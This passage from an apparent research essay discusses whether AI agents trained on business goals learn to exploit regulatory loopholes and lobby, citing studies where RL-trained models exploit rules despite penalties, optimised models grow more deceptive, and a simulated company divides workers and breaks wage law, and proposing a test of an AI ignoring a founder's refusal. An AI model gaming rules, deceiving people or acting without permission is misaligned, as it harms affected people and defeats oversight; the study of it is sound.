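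The usual safeguards worked poorly. Qwen often refused when the researchers bluntly asked it to hack a system, but almost never when they asked it to earn a high score. When asked to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by 20 delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number it eventually found. An owner who relied on the penalty for legal risk in the drone example might have the same problem, since using a loophole, by definition, doesn't break the rule.

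Liu and colleagues repeated the training with four other models.

| Model | Real loopholes found |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 51.88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.56% |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 46.88% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 46.25% |

The behaviour is therefore not limited to one model. But without untrained scores for comparison, these figures don't show how much each model gained from training. All four are lower than the 53.75 percent that the original Qwen model reached without training.

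Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real-world harm. Their simulator simplifies how institutions work, and the answer key contains only loopholes that regulators noticed. An AI judged whether a strategy matched an amendment, although it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 test pairs. The researchers did not test leading commercial models or agents that use tools, and they say that other defences, such as human review, might work better than the ones they tried.

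### Exploiting a rule is different from changing it

The experiment tested whether a model could exploit rules, not whether it could influence the people who write them. The program wrote its patches automatically, so there was no official to persuade, no vote to forecast and no rival seeking a different rule. Lobbying the regulator would have earned nothing unless it happened to be on the list of possible actions.

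Skill with loopholes could even make an AI less interested in politics. If the drone company found a cheap way to keep its aircraft technically within an operator's sight, it would have less reason to seek a new flight rule. Like the lender who disguises a loan as two sales, it might prefer that nobody reconsider the existing rule.

Finding loopholes and lobbying both require reading rules closely. Someone who can see that a definition leaves out a particular transaction can also propose an amendment that leaves it out on purpose. Writing a good rule is harder, and many of the automatic patches banned the visible trick without removing the reason it worked. When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds on five systems, later plans often kept the same trick and adopted the wording of the patches.

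### Training on votes and sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for audiences' support in simulated sales, elections and social media, a task that resembles political work. A 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 percent increase in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation and 16.3 percent more promotion of harmful behaviour.

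These percentages are relative increases, so they don't show how common disinformation was. A 188.6 percent increase could mean a rise from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 20 to about 58. The pattern is still worrying because it appeared even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

The election result shows that rewarding a model for votes can teach it to win more of them, at least in a simulation. It also suggests that the model may learn a style that works badly elsewhere. A company that depends on a regulator's trust, as Cruise did, could lose its permit over the kind of claim that wins votes from strangers.

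### Simulated companies and their regulators

An AI could practise politics in a business simulation if it included officials whom a company could influence. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a simulation with some of the necessary parts: a company, three workers, a court and a legislature in an isolated town. The model DeepSeek-Chat played every role. The researchers did not train it, so the company's behaviour came from its instructions and the model's general knowledge.

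The company agent's instructions were to maximise capital and long-term profit. It could change wages, hours and spending on safety, and it could sue workers but not fire them. It could also break the law if it judged that the likely gain outweighed the risk. It chose an action twice a month for four simulated months and described each one in a sentence of its own.

The company showed some political skill without any practice. In six runs with no laws, it tried eight times to divide the workers, for instance by offering some better terms. After seven of those attempts, fewer than two of the three workers kept protesting. The instructions had not suggested this tactic, which is the reverse of coalition building. In other runs, the company tested the law by paying $29.50 an hour when the minimum was $30, then restored the legal wage after workers sued.

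The company had little opportunity to change the law itself. The legislature revised the rules each month after reading a summary of lawsuits, so the company could influence it through litigation, but a decision to "lobby the legislature" would not have reached the legislature.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version with corruption, in which they say the company could exploit workers "by influencing legislators and judges". The researchers built this influence into the program, so the company didn't have to acquire it. Every ruling or law that favoured workers had a 70 percent chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The company took advantage of this by filing an average of 4.33 lawsuits per run, up from 0.83, while the workers' lawsuits fell from 7 to 3.67. The program could also add a passage about corruption to the company's instructions, which may explain part of the change.

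Newer market simulations include regulation in more limited forms. In *Institutional AI* (2026), each company agent sees the last 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and decides how much of each good to produce. It can keep notes on its plans, but the rules appear only in its prompt. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) represents the regulator in one test only as a warning that an antitrust authority is watching and may punish persistently high prices. Another test uses a third firm that sets random prices around the level expected from two competing firms. An agent that can only choose quantities or prices cannot lobby, even if lobbying would be profitable.

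*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) comes closer to political influence. In its setup, two traders, Alice and Bob, each choose an AI model to bargain for them, and a regulator picks the market rules that produce the fairest results on average. The dataset covers about 80,000 simulated games. Suppose the regulator would choose market A, but Alice earns more in market B. If a new model would make results in A much less fair, releasing it could lead the regulator to switch to B. Alice would then get better rules without saying anything to the regulator. This kind of influence requires a good understanding of how the regulator decides, but no skill at persuasion.

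### Why real politics is a poor teacher

The main reason to doubt that an AI could learn political skill from business outcomes is that real politics gives little feedback. Results arrive late, depend on many people and rarely repeat under the same conditions.

A company makes thousands of other decisions during an eleven-month wait like Zoox's, and a reward based on the company's final value doesn't show which decisions helped. Some training methods also give less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 1 percent a day, a reward that arrives after 330 days keeps less than 4 percent of its value.

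The effect of lobbying is also small compared with luck. In the drone example, lobbying raised the chance of a favourable rule from 40 to 48 percent. Of 100 companies that lobbied, 48 would get the rule on average, but 40 would have got it anyway. The other 52 would not, and training on those failures could make an AI less likely to lobby even though lobbying was worthwhile.

An approximate calculation shows how much experience an AI would need. If n companies lobby and n similar companies don't, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

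√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.52)/n]

For the 8-point difference to be twice its standard error, each group must contain about 306 companies, or more than 600 in total. With Kang's estimate of 1.2 points and the same starting chance, each group must contain over 13,000. Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour without passing a statistical test, but it relies on the same noisy results.

Those companies would also need to face similar decisions. An agency may settle a drone rule and not return to it for years. By then, it may have different officials and opponents, so a tactic that worked the first time could fail. Loophole training avoided these problems because a simulator with fixed rules scored each plan immediately. Liu and colleagues chose fixed rules because people and AI models give inconsistent rewards when asked to judge long chains of social consequences.

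### How training could get around this

A developer could use simulated institutions to give an AI more practice. A simulated agency can decide in seconds, then consider the same proposal again with only one argument changed. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several possible components: simulations of US Senate committees, AI agents used to predict recorded votes, and LegalSim, which looks for harmful strategies that still follow legal procedure.

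The difficulty is making simulated officials behave like real ones. If a simulated mayor gives in whenever 20,000 emails arrive, training will teach an AI to send 20,000 emails, which a real mayor may ignore.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues showed how much the choice of model can matter. They gave 10,000 simulated people a scenario in which a stranger spills beer on them in a bar and shoves them. For one developed country, 12 percent of the people simulated by Llama 3.3 hit the stranger with a bottle, compared with 0.25 percent of those simulated by Qwen2.5. Qwen's figure is close to the country's recorded assault rate of 0.26 percent, but the two rates measure different things. Most people never face that scenario in a given year, so the share who would respond violently should be higher than the assault rate. A simulator can therefore match a real statistic without making the predictions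 about individual behaviour that a lobbyist needs.

A developer could instead reward intermediate steps. The drone company's AI might earn points when an agency answers its letter, a legislator uses its draft, or it correctly predicts a committee vote. This feedback would arrive much sooner than a final rule and be easier to connect to a particular action.

Rewarding individual steps can also teach the wrong behavior. An AI that earns a point for every meeting might send officials flattering requests and waste their time once they agree. One that earns points for accurate forecasts has fewer ways to cheat, provided it can't choose to forecast only easy votes. Step rewards should therefore work better for teaching analysis than for teaching relationship-building, because it is hard to measure whether an official trusts someone.

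An AI may not need direct practice to gain political skill, and this explanation requires the least new technology. A person who has never lobbied can read about a regulator, realise that an exemption would help their company and make a reasonable plan. Training on long business tasks could improve a model's general planning ability, which it could combine with political knowledge from text. The company in *Law in Silico* divided its workers without being trained on labour disputes, and the café's AI worked out that it needed permits.

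This makes it plausible that an AI would suggest political work unprompted, even if it never gets useful feedback from a real campaign. Weak feedback is a much stronger objection to the claim that an AI would become expert at that work. An AI may know from general knowledge to look for an ally on a committee, but not which member will keep a promise.

### Which skills would come first

An AI would likely learn to draft laws and find loopholes before it learned other political skills. It would have many laws and amendments to learn from, and another model or a lawyer can check a draft quickly. Liu and colleagues measured improvement at finding loopholes after only ten rounds of training.

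Forecasting votes should also be relatively easy to learn. Legislatures publish thousands of votes, so a developer can test predictions against known results without waiting for a new bill. The few legislators who might change their minds will still be difficult to predict, because they provide far fewer examples than loyal party members do.

Training can also make an AI more persuasive in short conversations, because a developer can measure a change of opinion within minutes. AI already does better in these conversations than expert human debaters, though its advantage may not extend to persuading officials. Negotiation and coalition building will probably take longer to learn. An AI can practice both in simulations, but the simulated groups must have believable interests and be willing to walk away from a bad deal.

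Building relationships with officials would probably be the last political skill an AI learned. The feedback takes years, a simulation can hardly reproduce it, and trust may depend on whether the official believes a person will take responsibility for a false claim. But an AI could prepare material for a trusted human lobbyist, so a company could use the AI's other political skills long before the AI learned this one.

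### A test of unprompted political action

An experiment could test whether business training leads an AI to do political work that nobody requested. Researchers would give the AI a simulated drone company, a budget, email and the goal of making the company valuable over several simulated years. The instructions would not mention lobbying, and the software would have no built-in option for it. The AI would have to discover that a rule limited the company and decide how to respond. A regulator and legislators would have to read its messages and have the power to change the rule, while rivals and residents could argue against the change.

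The researchers could separate the three routes by comparing four versions of the same model. The first would have no extra training. The second would have practised running companies under fixed rules, and the third under rules that could change. The fourth would have practised only negotiation and finding loopholes. If only the third version lobbied, that would point to reinforcement learning on political results. If the fourth lobbied but the first did not, that would be evidence of transfer. If all four lobbied equally often, imitation would be the more likely explanation.

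The researchers should also vary how much the rule is worth and how much it costs to influence. An outcome-directed planner should lobby when a rule is worth $120 million to the company and influence is cheap, but usually not when the rule is worth only $1 million. A model that merely copies business plans might mention regulators in both cases. A hundred runs of each version would be enough to tell a lobbying rate of 10 percent from one of 30 percent, though smaller differences would need more runs.

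The records should show whether the AI suggested a campaign, asked permission to start one or started one without asking, and whether it told officials the truth and used its own name. In a separate group of runs, the founder could refuse permission, to test whether the AI accepts the refusal or finds another way to contact the regulator. Even a carefully designed simulation might seem artificial to the model and change its behaviour, so the researchers would then need to look for the same pattern in records from real companies that had given an AI a budget and a broad business goal.
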